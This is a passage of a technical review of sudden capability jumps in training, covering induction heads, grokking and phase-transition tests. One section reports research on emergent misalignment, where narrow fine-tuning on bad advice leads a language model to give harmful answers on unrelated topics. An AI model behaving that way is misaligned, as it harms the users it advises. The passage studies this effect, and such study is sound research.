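The Pythia models do have them, and Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used them to follow subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They looked at eleven models, including ten runs of one size. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten runs had a median accuracy of 97%.

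Part of this leap comes from the scoring. To get credit for a pair, a model had to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The early models always preferred the singular verb, so they got no pairs right, although their accuracy on single sentences was already about 50%.

The set of heads behind this ability kept changing after the score had settled. In the larger model, two heads in one layer carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural at step 2,000. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. None of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

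Disabling the leading heads of a finished model can therefore miss the ones that mattered during the jump. A weak effect from disabling them, like the one in GPT-2, doesn't contradict the result of suppressing the structure in BERT. To identify what the jump depended on, a researcher has to intervene during training or at checkpoints close to the jump.

### What else the penalty changes

Most grammatically linked words are close together, so penalizing attention between them also affects attention to nearby words in general. In Chen and colleagues' suppressed networks, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The networks' grammar may have suffered because they used nearby words less, rather than because they lacked attention heads for particular grammatical links.

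To separate these explanations, a researcher could penalise attention between words that have no grammatical link but are as far apart as the linked pairs, adjusting λ to make the penalty as large as the original one. If BLiMP accuracy falls just as much, the drop is not specific to grammatical links.

A penalty can also make a network worse at everything, but a higher loss alone doesn't explain the fall in BLiMP accuracy. Suppression raised the loss at step 100,000 from 1.77 to 2.02, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 17% to 13%. Promotion raised the loss further, to 2.39, yet grammar stayed at its normal level. Suppression and promotion may still have damaged the networks in different ways.

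Aoyama and Wilcox also found that, at the end of training, the predictions of their penalised GPT-2 models generally matched human reading times better than the normal model's did. Losing the structure may have caused this, or it may be a separate effect of the penalty.

The penalty is also incomplete, because γ counts only the head with the largest weight in each direction. One head that puts a weight of 0.9 on a linked word adds 0.9 to the sum, but nine heads that each put a weight of 0.1 on it add only 0.1 in total. A network could keep some of the same information by spreading it over many heads, and UAS might not detect this. This is one possible reason the suppressed networks kept much of their grammatical ability.

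Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty is specific enough for the cause to be either the structure or something closely associated with it. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't identify which heads or grammatical links the ability required.

### Earlier growth in the weights

The jump in UAS shows that attention patterns changed quickly, but the weights that produce them may have been developing for much longer. A head calculates the raw score for a pair of words by turning one into a list of numbers called a query and the other into a list called a key, then multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

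Suppose the relevant parts of the query and the key both grow from zero at a constant rate over the first 25,000 steps, so that the raw score for the right word reaches 10. The text has 512 tokens, and the other 511 have a raw score of zero throughout. The right word's attention weight is then e^s / (e^s + 511), where s is its raw score.

| Quantity | 10% of its rise | 90% of its rise | Transition width |
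|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key strength | step 2,500 | step 22,500 | 20,000 steps |
| Raw score | about step 7,900 | about step 23,700 | about 15,800 steps |
| Attention weight | about step 15,900 | about step 22,700 | about 6,800 steps |

At step 10,000, the query and key have reached 40% of their final strength, but the attention weight is still only about 1%. The weight then rises almost as sharply as the structure in BERT, whose jump Chen and colleagues measured over a window of 5,000 steps. Their continuous check doesn't rule out such hidden growth, because the attention weight is a nonlinear function of the raw score. Plotting the raw scores of the eventual grammar heads from the start of training would show whether something similar happened in BERT.

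The behaviour may also have improved gradually, on some sentences before others. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small language models for 2,000 steps and divided BLiMP pairs by whether the phrase that decides which sentence is grammatical appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammatical rule, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs whose phrase had appeared.

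A network may therefore handle familiar phrases correctly before it can apply the rule to new ones, and averaging the two groups hides the difference. The evidence is limited, because Muckatira and colleagues kept only rules with a clear delay and dropped a sixth that had none. They showed that random groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays, but phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words. Matching the two groups for word frequency would show how much of the delay comes from having seen the exact phrase.

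Another training experiment could test whether BERT's jump depends on what the grammar heads learn beforehand. A researcher would start from a checkpoint at step 15,000, reset the query and key weights of the heads that later track grammar to their initial values, and continue training. A control run would reset the same number of other heads. If the jump comes much later only when the grammar heads are reset, those heads had been making useful progress before it was visible in UAS. If the jump comes at the usual step in both runs, that progress was either absent or easy to replace.

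## Separate a circuit into its parts: induction heads

Chen and colleagues' penalty acted on a whole attention structure at once, so it couldn't show whether the structure's parts developed at different speeds. Researchers can test this in the induction head, a small circuit that continues repeated text, because they know which steps it performs. They can supply some of those steps ready-made and watch a network learn the rest.

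### How an induction head works

Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is a token. The pattern suggests that C comes next. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict it:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now holds a record of B.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, takes the latest token, B, and searches for an earlier position whose record matches. It finds C, attends to it and raises C's logit.

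This works even on random sequences that were never in the training data, so the model isn't using a memorised table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why an ordinary transformer needs two layers for it. A head computes the attention score for two positions only from what those positions contain. Without the first step, the position of C contains nothing about B, so the second head can't find that position.

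Either step alone does little to improve predictions on repeated text, because records of previous tokens don't help until another head uses them, and a head that searches for matching records fails if there are none. Sparse parity has the same problem. The problem is milder in real text, where a previous-token head can also help a model predict from the last two words instead of one.

### The jump in Olsson and colleagues' models

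Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They defined an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that benefits more from the extra context has a larger gap between the two losses.

In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump in the curve.

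Predictions on single words changed as you would expect if the model were copying. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The score comes from the loss, so a pass/fail rule can't have caused the jump. How long the jump took is less certain, because the larger models had only about 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step number of the one before. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is also a doubling, so the change could have taken all of it or only a small part.

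The small models had a checkpoint every 50 steps, and their change took place between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens. That span is a fifth of their 10-billion-token run, but it would be less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to show the heads forming, so the researchers retrained a 14-million-weight model and saved it every 100 steps. These checkpoints showed the induction score rising in the heads that became induction heads, while the other heads stayed inactive.

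The learning rate schedule alone doesn't explain the jump, since one-layer models trained on the same schedule didn't show one. But it may have contributed, because warmup in the small models ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside their window.

### Building one part into the network

If the jump has to wait for a previous-token head, building that head's work into the network should bring the jump forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared keys". In place of the key k(j) at position j, which a head compares with queries, they used a mixture:

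new key(j) = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. When s = 0.5, half of C's key comes from B, so a single head can find C by searching for B.

One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and in two-layer models the jump came earlier. The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation that the jump marks the point where a model learns to combine its layers in general, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is weaker evidence for large models, because other mechanisms may contribute there.

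Supplying one part of the circuit made it possible for the one-layer models to improve, but they still improved abruptly. This suggests that what they had left to learn also has interacting parts.

### Holding parts fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated those parts in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer. Every training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give the repeated character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

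The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The learning rate was constant throughout.

They then retrained the network with some of its internal activity clamped, meaning that from the first step they replaced one part's output with what a perfect version would produce. The other parts learned as usual.

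| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
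| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The jump remained as long as the network still had to learn at least two of the circuit's three parts: recording the previous token, matching the query to that record, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked copying because they assumed it was easy.

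In a variation, Singh and colleagues supplied the matching step and adjusted its quality to show how one part of the circuit depends on another. With perfect matching, the loss fell smoothly. As they made the matching worse, the loss fell more slowly, and when the supplied head no longer favoured the right label, the usual plateau and drop returned.

The parts also explain when the jump happens. Training on more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change delayed the jump in the full network. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that the formation of induction heads in language models also depends strongly on how often word pairs repeat in the training text and how reliably the second word follows the first.

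### Many heads do not explain the sharpness

Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions were largely additive. The finished network got about 98% of answers right with only the strongest head switched on, and about the same with only that head switched off, because the weaker ones together made up for the loss.

Barez and colleagues cite this result as a case where many heads that each develop gradually combine to produce a sharp transition. Adding the heads' gradual effects can't make the transition sharp, for the same reason that an average can't change faster than its fastest-changing example.

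The experiments also support this. Singh and colleagues trained the network eight more times, each time with a different single head active in the second layer. All eight networks learned the task and still had a plateau and a drop, but later than the full network. Extra heads made learning faster, but the drop is sharp because the steps that each head relies on interact.

### How much sharpness a product gives

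The parts of an induction head combine more like a product than a sum, because the output is useless if any part is missing. Suppose two parts each grow steadily from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, and the output is their product:

| Step | Each part | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70,000 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 90,000 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The output lags behind the parts and then catches up, but few people would call the curve a jump. Its transition is about 63,000 steps wide, compared with 80,000 for each part, and a third part would narrow it to about 50,000. Multiplication alone therefore explains only a little of the sharpness.

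The rest comes from feedback during training. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model of three lists of numbers that have to multiply to a target. With one number in each list and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) × b × c

If b and c are both 0.01, a receives a learning signal 10,000 times weaker than it would if they were both 1. Each part learns slowly at first because the others are still poor, but once they improve a little, they speed up one another's learning.

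In the next table, each unfinished part starts at 0.01 and each finished part is fixed at 1. One unit of time is how long a single part takes to close about 63% of its gap to 1 when the others are finished.

| Parts left to learn | Time until output reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 2.2 | 96% |
| Two | 3.5 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Three | 98 | 2.0 | 2% |

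The rise takes about the same time in all three cases, but the wait before it varies. A rise that takes 2 units looks sudden after a wait of 98. In the real network, supplying parts also shortened the drop, so the toy model captures the plateau better than the speed of the drop.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that a similarly small number of variables can describe the training of a simplified two-layer transformer. It proved that, under idealised conditions, training moves the weights along only 19 directions, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of these mattered by the end, one for each step of the induction head. Training only those three, with the others held at zero, produced almost the same drop in loss, slightly earlier.

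They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order, and that for long contexts the waiting time grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the entire data distribution, so the exact law may not hold in ordinary training.

This kind of feedback doesn't need special data to start. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to a model's induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over the run, even though the induction score jumped. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when moved into the window where the heads formed, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked.

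The paper concludes that induction heads form by "steady accumulation" until the number of training tokens reaches a critical level. There is good evidence that no burst of unusual text caused the jump. But this evidence doesn't show that anything inside the network accumulated steadily, because the three-part model above would jump even on perfectly uniform data.

The mix of data can still change when induction heads form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Murfet, who gave some tokens more weight in the loss of a 3-million-parameter language model. Depending on how the tokens were weighted, the heads formed earlier, later or not at all.

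### Whether the parts were gradual

The separate parts improved smoothly in runs where the other parts were perfect from the start, but they jumped in the normal run. Singh and colleagues showed this by taking checkpoints of the normal run, perfecting everything except the part being measured, and recording the loss. The smooth curves therefore don't show that the original jump was an illusion.

Halfway through the wait in the three-part model, each part has only doubled, from 0.01 to about 0.02. Each part then takes about 9 units to make most of its rise, compared with 2 for the output. The parts change less abruptly than the output, but they are almost as flat for most of the run.

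A circuit can therefore form abruptly even if each of its parts would be learned gradually once the others were ready. Whether the change looks abrupt depends on the level examined and on whether the other parts were clamped. A single part is learned smoothly in a clamped run but jumps in a normal one, and the behaviour that needs all the parts jumps even more sharply. These results are consistent, but a paper that reports only one of them can seem to settle the dispute in either direction.

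The circuit's set of heads is another level with its own timing. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models with about a billion active weights each. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already identifiable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But only about a third of the heads that appeared in either the early or the final circuit appeared in both. For example, if an early circuit had 20 heads, a final one had 12, and they shared 8, the shared heads would be two-thirds of the final circuit but a third of the 24 heads involved.

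As with subject-verb agreement, a model can therefore gain the ability early while the heads that produce it keep changing. Xu's data include only ten checkpoints per model, too few to show how abruptly the first version formed.

### Whether the combination is the ability

Defenders of real jumps can accept all of this and reply that the ability consists of the parts working together. A network that records previous tokens but can't match them has almost none of an induction head's usefulness, even though it has one of the parts. On this view, if the parts start working together within a small share of the training run, a real ability appeared quickly.

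Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, offer a way to make this idea precise. They divide the information that several parts carry about an outcome into three kinds: what only one part provides, what several parts duplicate, and what is available only from the parts taken together, which they call synergy. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

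total information = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

When Y is the parity of two random bits, for example, all the information the bits carry about Y is synergistic, because neither bit alone helps to predict Y. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Unlike many claims about emergent abilities, this criterion doesn't depend on the scoring method.

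Evidence of synergy supports the view that an ability can belong to a combination of parts rather than to any single part. It doesn't establish that the ability appeared suddenly, because synergy can also grow slowly. In the example with two steadily growing parts, the output depends on both throughout but still takes most of the run to rise. The measured amount of synergy can also depend on the method used to calculate it, because some methods are based on incompatible principles.

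Clamping explains why an induction head forms abruptly, and explaining the event through simpler parts doesn't make it less real, just as a chemical reaction that speeds itself up is still real once explained. But how quickly the parts begin to work together needs separate evidence. A researcher could calculate the synergy between the previous-token, matching and copying steps at closely spaced checkpoints and measure its transition width. If synergy rose over the same few hundred training steps as the in-context learning score, the parts began to work together during the jump. If it rose much earlier, they were already working together and something else was keeping the score from rising.

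## Test for a phase transition

Feedback between the parts of a circuit can make the circuit form abruptly, but an abrupt change isn't necessarily a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The term describes how a change behaves as the system grows, so testing for one takes many training runs.

### What the term requires

In physics, a phase transition happens when a setting such as temperature passes a critical value and the system changes from one kind of state to another. An iron magnet loses its magnetisation when heated above about 770 °C. Magnetisation is the order parameter of this transition because it is nonzero below that temperature and zero above it.

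For a neural network, the order parameter must differ from the score that the transition is supposed to explain. If test accuracy is used as both, the claim of a phase transition means only that accuracy jumped. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, reject training loss and test accuracy as order parameters because neither measures how the network represents its inputs. There is no standard method for finding a better quantity. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats a physicists' remark that choosing an order parameter is an art.

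The change must also get sharper as the system grows. A smooth crossover stays rounded however large the system is, so a steep curve at one size isn't enough to identify a phase transition.

Freezing water is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. Both phases can exist under the same conditions, and water can stay liquid for a while below 0 °C, so physicists test for a first-order transition by looking for hysteresis and two separate groups of outcomes. The magnet's transition is continuous, so it need not show either. Finding these signs supports a first-order transition, but their absence doesn't rule out a continuous one.

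Training time is also an awkward substitute for temperature. A physicist usually holds the temperature fixed and waits for the system to settle, but a network in the middle of training hasn't settled.

### Test whether the jump sharpens with size

To test a training curve, a researcher trains systems of increasing size and divides each transition width by the onset time, the step at which the quantity reaches 10% of its rise. If the onset comes at steps 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 and the widths are 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 steps, the ratio falls from 30% to 15% to 7.5%. This favours a transition, even though the rise takes more steps each time, whereas a ratio that stays near 30% favours a smooth crossover. The order parameter should sharpen along with the score, because a threshold in the score can make it sharpen even if the order parameter does not.

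It is not obvious what to enlarge, because changing network width, the seemingly natural choice, can change the kind of learning that takes place. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, triggered a transition by shrinking a network from 2,800 to 700 units. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the threshold for learning moved as width increased. Bi and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and enlarged the task by using a larger modulus for clock arithmetic. They acknowledge that a fixed network would eventually become too small for the task.

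A change caused by ordinary feedback can also pass this test. In Barak and colleagues' idealised parity network with three hidden coordinates, a few weights speed up one another's growth. By the formulas given earlier, the transition width for accuracy is about 14% of the onset time with 300 input coordinates, 4% with 3,000 and 1% with 30,000. The ratio shrinks towards zero, although the weights follow a smooth equation throughout. Some people would call this a phase transition, but the test shows only that the change sharpens and doesn't identify the cause.

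A limit on training time can also create a false boundary, because slow runs that are stopped early look like failures. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports that the smallest share of data that allows grokking is hard to locate, because networks trained on close to that share take extremely long to grok.

### Size tests on modular addition

Bi and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition with 13 prime moduli between 53 and 251. They used ten different shares of the addition table as training data and 50 random seeds for each combination. For their order parameter, they recorded the network's internal activity on held-back sums and found the directions in which it varied most:

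m = log(variance along the top five directions ÷ variance along all the others)

The value of m is 0 when the top five directions hold half the variance and about 4.6 when they hold 99%. A network that has organised its numbers into a few waves should have a high m.

They plotted the final m against the share of training data, and the rise became steeper as the modulus p increased. They then calculated a ratio that physicists use to locate transitions, known as a Binder cumulant:

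U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote an average over seeds. Near a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed at a training share of about 39%, and at about 42% in a finer set of runs with moduli up to 397.

The peak in the variation of m between seeds should also keep growing with size at a transition but level off in a crossover. In the finer runs, a power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 points of AIC, a standard measure for comparing models. Taken at face value, this makes the power law about 4,400 times better supported. But there are only six peaks, one for each modulus, and Bi and colleagues tried only one simple formula for levelling off, as they point out.

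This is good evidence that the finished network's organisation depends more sharply on the share of data used for training as the task grows. It doesn't show how quickly any one network changed. The runs lasted at most 40,000 steps. With 40% of the table as training data, that allows more than 10,000 passes through the data at p = 53 but only about 320 at p = 397. The boundary may therefore partly separate fast runs from slow ones. Extending the runs near the boundary would show whether it moves.

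Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, applied a size test to training time. They trained 350 two-layer networks on modular addition, using seven values of the modulus p, and recorded when each network first reached 50% test accuracy. The standard deviation of these times, divided by their mean, fell in proportion to p^(−0.71), so doubling the modulus reduced it by about 39%.

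This test measures how closely the runs agree, not how fast each one improves. In the main set of 30 runs at p = 97, every network reached 99% accuracy between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Average accuracy had risen most steeply at epoch 145, so the rise lasted much longer than the gap between the fastest and slowest runs. The seeds also determined which sums were in the training set. A larger modulus gives a larger training set, so random differences between samples matter less, which alone could make the runs agree more closely.

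The accuracy curves from Chen, Wang and colleagues are more relevant. When they rescaled time by a power of the modulus p, the average curves for the seven moduli fell onto a single curve. The relative width of the average rise therefore shrank as the task grew, as expected in a phase transition. But accuracy is the measure whose abrupt rise needs explaining. Their order parameter, the sum of the squared weights, is above zero both before and after the transition.

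They also predicted five scaling exponents using a procedure that merges pairs of neurons, and the predictions agreed with direct fits to the training curves to within 10%. Each fit used a different range of epochs, so the agreement would be more convincing if one range had worked for all the fits.

### Raise and lower a setting

A researcher can test for hysteresis by raising a setting such as regularisation in small steps and then lowering it again, letting the network settle after each step. In a first-order transition, the network should lose a feature at one value of the setting and regain it at a different one. If the two values are the same, or get closer when the network has longer to settle, hysteresis does not explain the abrupt change.

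Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study a case where the mathematics is simple. Their network is linear, meaning that it just multiplies its inputs by three layers of weights. Let λ be how strongly the network has learned a feature whose true strength is 0.8, and let β be the strength of the penalty on large weights. The loss from that feature is

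½(λ − 0.8)² + 1.5 × β × λ^(2/3)

The penalty term rises so steeply near λ = 0 that learning a little of the feature increases the penalty more than it reduces the rest of the loss. This makes λ = 0 a local minimum for any positive β. A second minimum, where the network has learned the feature, exists when β is below about 0.35, but it has a lower loss than the first only when β is below about 0.29.

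If β rises slowly, a network that has the feature keeps it until β reaches 0.35. When β falls again, a network at λ = 0 stays there even after the other minimum becomes lower, unless something pushes it over the barrier between them. Physicists call such a state metastable.

Slow adjustment can look like hysteresis, because a network that needs 50,000 steps to settle will lag behind a setting that changes every 5,000. A better test repeats the sweep but waits several times as long at each setting. A real metastable state may also decay eventually, so a gap that shrinks a little with longer waits is hard to interpret. The gap that Varma and colleagues found between new networks and networks that started from the full solution should be tested this way.

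*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers a rival account in which slow adjustment fully explains grokking. It compares the network to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes a glass. In this account, the optimiser traps the weights in a poor solution, and they then relax slowly towards a better one. The state of a glass also depends on its history, even though a glass forms without a standard phase transition.

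### Grokking as noise-driven escape

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that a grokking network is stuck in a metastable state until the noise in its batch gradients pushes it over the barrier. They tested this with a linear network of 170 weights and a task with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8:

| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 epochs |
| Stronger feature already learned | about 5,500 epochs |
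| Trained until it had lost both features | more than 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

The experimenters created the trapped starting points by first training the network with a stronger penalty. The plateau and abrupt escape resemble grokking, but the experimenters trapped the network deliberately.

If noise drives the escape, the average waiting time τ should follow the Arrhenius law, which also describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions:

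log τ = constant + ΔE / T

ΔE is the height of the barrier. T acts as the temperature and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Across five learning rates, a straight line accounted for 99.1% of the variance in log τ. This is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems, because a straight line would still account for about 91% if there were no barrier and the waiting time were inversely proportional to the learning rate.

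The slope of the line implies a barrier of about 0.15, which is 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest way out. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions. But in their formula, the correction for those directions is proportional to T, so dividing it by T leaves a constant. A constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the correction doesn't explain the difference.

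The direction of the escape is also puzzling. Ersoy and Wiesner take the state with both features learned to have the lowest loss at β = 0.32, the value used in these runs. But by the formula above, learning the weaker feature raises its contribution to the loss from about 0.32 to about 0.34.

The run that looks most like ordinary grokking used only 25 training examples. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply towards training error. But the batch size was 64, so unless the program drew some examples more than once, every step used the whole training set and there was no batch noise to drive the escape.

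The experiments show that a linear network can stay in a poor state for a long time and then leave it abruptly. Applying this to ordinary networks is an extrapolation. Ersoy and Wiesner cite earlier work in which nonlinear networks had similar transitions as regularisation changed, but they did not measure escape times in such networks. Batch noise can't be necessary for grokking in general, because networks trained by Nanda and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues grokked while using all their training data at every step.

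### Repeat the run with many seeds

A third test is to train many networks that differ only in their random seeds and plot a histogram of the outcomes. Near a first-order transition, the runs should form two groups with few in between, and fewer still as the system grows. A single group favours a crossover or a continuous transition. Bi and colleagues found only one group in their largest systems, which counts against a first-order transition at those sizes. However, the Binder ratio became strongly negative in the same systems, which can be a sign of a first-order transition, so they leave the type of transition open.

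Five seeds are rarely enough. If 10% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, but 30 runs will all fail only 4% of the time.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports the best evidence that runs form two groups. In its addition experiment, 200 transformers of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups even under a continuous metric, which was the highest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over the test.

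As the models grew, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs generally rose gradually. Runs did abruptly begin to split into successes and failures, at three layers in one series and two attention heads per layer in another, and smaller networks never succeeded.

The same study also tested multiple-choice questions. It used 80 copies of a language model with 0.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each copy to different random values, and trained the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to 0% and others 25% or more. The losses were also clearly split, and a single group would produce such a split by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

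Random guessing would score 25%, so this split mainly separates models that had learned to answer with a valid letter from those that hadn't. The two groups behave differently, but they may not differ in how well they know the subject.

In a clearer case, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one. With three layers, 80 runs formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% by consistently applying the wrong rule.

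All these histograms show networks at the end of training. A histogram from the middle of training can show two groups just because the networks improve at different times. Suppose every network eventually succeeds, each rise takes 500 steps, and the rises start at times spread evenly over 10,000 steps. Halfway through, about 95% of the networks will be either before or after their rise. The two groups are evidence that each rise is short, but not that there are two stable states. Continuing all the runs would distinguish the cases, because the lower group would empty if the networks differed only in timing.

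### Synergy and the local learning coefficient

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for a collective change in synergy, the information that neurons carry only in combination. They trained a two-layer network on arithmetic modulo 97, sorted its 250 neurons into ten groups and measured the synergy between groups during training. They attribute grokking to synergistic interactions between neurons.

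Synergy is a reasonable candidate for an order parameter because it is distinct from accuracy. But five seeds at one modulus can't show whether the change gets sharper as the system grows, and sorting neurons into groups hides any synergy within a group. Clauw and colleagues also describe their causal results as preliminary. In the same experiments, stronger weight decay shortened the delay before grokking and made the jump sharper, so sharpness can vary with the training settings even when the system's size is fixed.

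Another candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can move without increasing the loss. A lower value means more freedom. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. With two weights a and b, the bowl-shaped loss a² + b² gives λ = 1, while the loss a² gives λ = ½ because b can change without affecting it.

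If the coefficient changes while the loss stays flat, the network has probably moved to a region with a different shape, which is evidence that it was still changing during the plateau. Barez and colleagues report that in transformers such changes have coincided with the formation of known structures, though researchers mostly matched the two after training. The coefficient can't identify which structure formed or show that the structure caused a later jump. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring the coefficient "extremely non-trivial" and relies on a random sampling method with carefully tuned settings. An apparent jump in the coefficient needs checking under several settings, especially since the definition assumes a local minimum and a network in mid-transition may not be at one.

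### Emergent misalignment in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. When that dataset contains bad advice on one narrow topic, such as risky financial tips, a language model can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition during this training in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They froze the original model and trained only a small added set of weights, called an adapter. The smallest such adapter changes a layer through two lists of numbers, or vectors. The direction of these vectors rotated rapidly around the time the bad behaviour appeared.

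Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on a model with 14 billion weights. If v(t) is one of the lists at step t, they calculated the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The result is −1 if the list moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. A spike appeared near step 200 of the first phase of training on bad advice, but it reportedly didn't track bad behaviour. No similar spike appeared when the model was later trained on good advice and then on bad advice again.

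This weakens the case for the rotation as an order parameter, but the comparison is flawed because the rotation graph comes from the smallest adapter and the behaviour scores come from a larger one. The measure is also sensitive to noise. If the list moves at random, the two differences are unrelated and their cosine is about 0, so the cosine can rise from −1 just because steady learning has slowed down.

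The gradient is also an unreliable guide to timing. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that behaviour shifted later in training than the peak in gradient size suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had on average completed 93% of their learning on the narrow task before broad misalignment appeared. Those runs had 40 steps and a checkpoint every five, so a change between two checkpoints could have taken up to an eighth of the run.

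Rao and colleagues also tested for hysteresis by alternating between training on bad and good financial advice. Most of the apparent dependence on training history came from the data, in which the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With those answers, about 40 good examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned even when trained on bad advice again. After the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

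*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for path dependence differently, by varying the learning schedule. It found no convincing runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and remained better aligned. If misaligned and aligned solutions were both stable at the same training loss, some schedules might have reached the aligned one. But the schedules may not have differed enough. A stronger test would fine-tune an aligned and a misaligned model on the same data for long enough to see whether their behaviour converged.

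## Ask whether hidden progress gives warning

If something inside a network grows throughout a plateau, an observer might be able to predict the jump that follows. A developer who could measure the right quantity at step 20,000 might learn that a new skill was due around step 60,000, and would have time to prepare tests for it or stop the run.

But a quantity that changes gradually isn't necessarily predictable. Suppose a random walk moves one unit forwards or backwards at random at each step. The best forecast of its later position is its current position, yet after 10,000 steps that forecast is typically off by about 100 units. To use hidden progress as a warning, a forecaster has to know before the jump which quantity to measure, extrapolate it correctly, and know how it relates to behaviour.

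### Extrapolating a smooth curve

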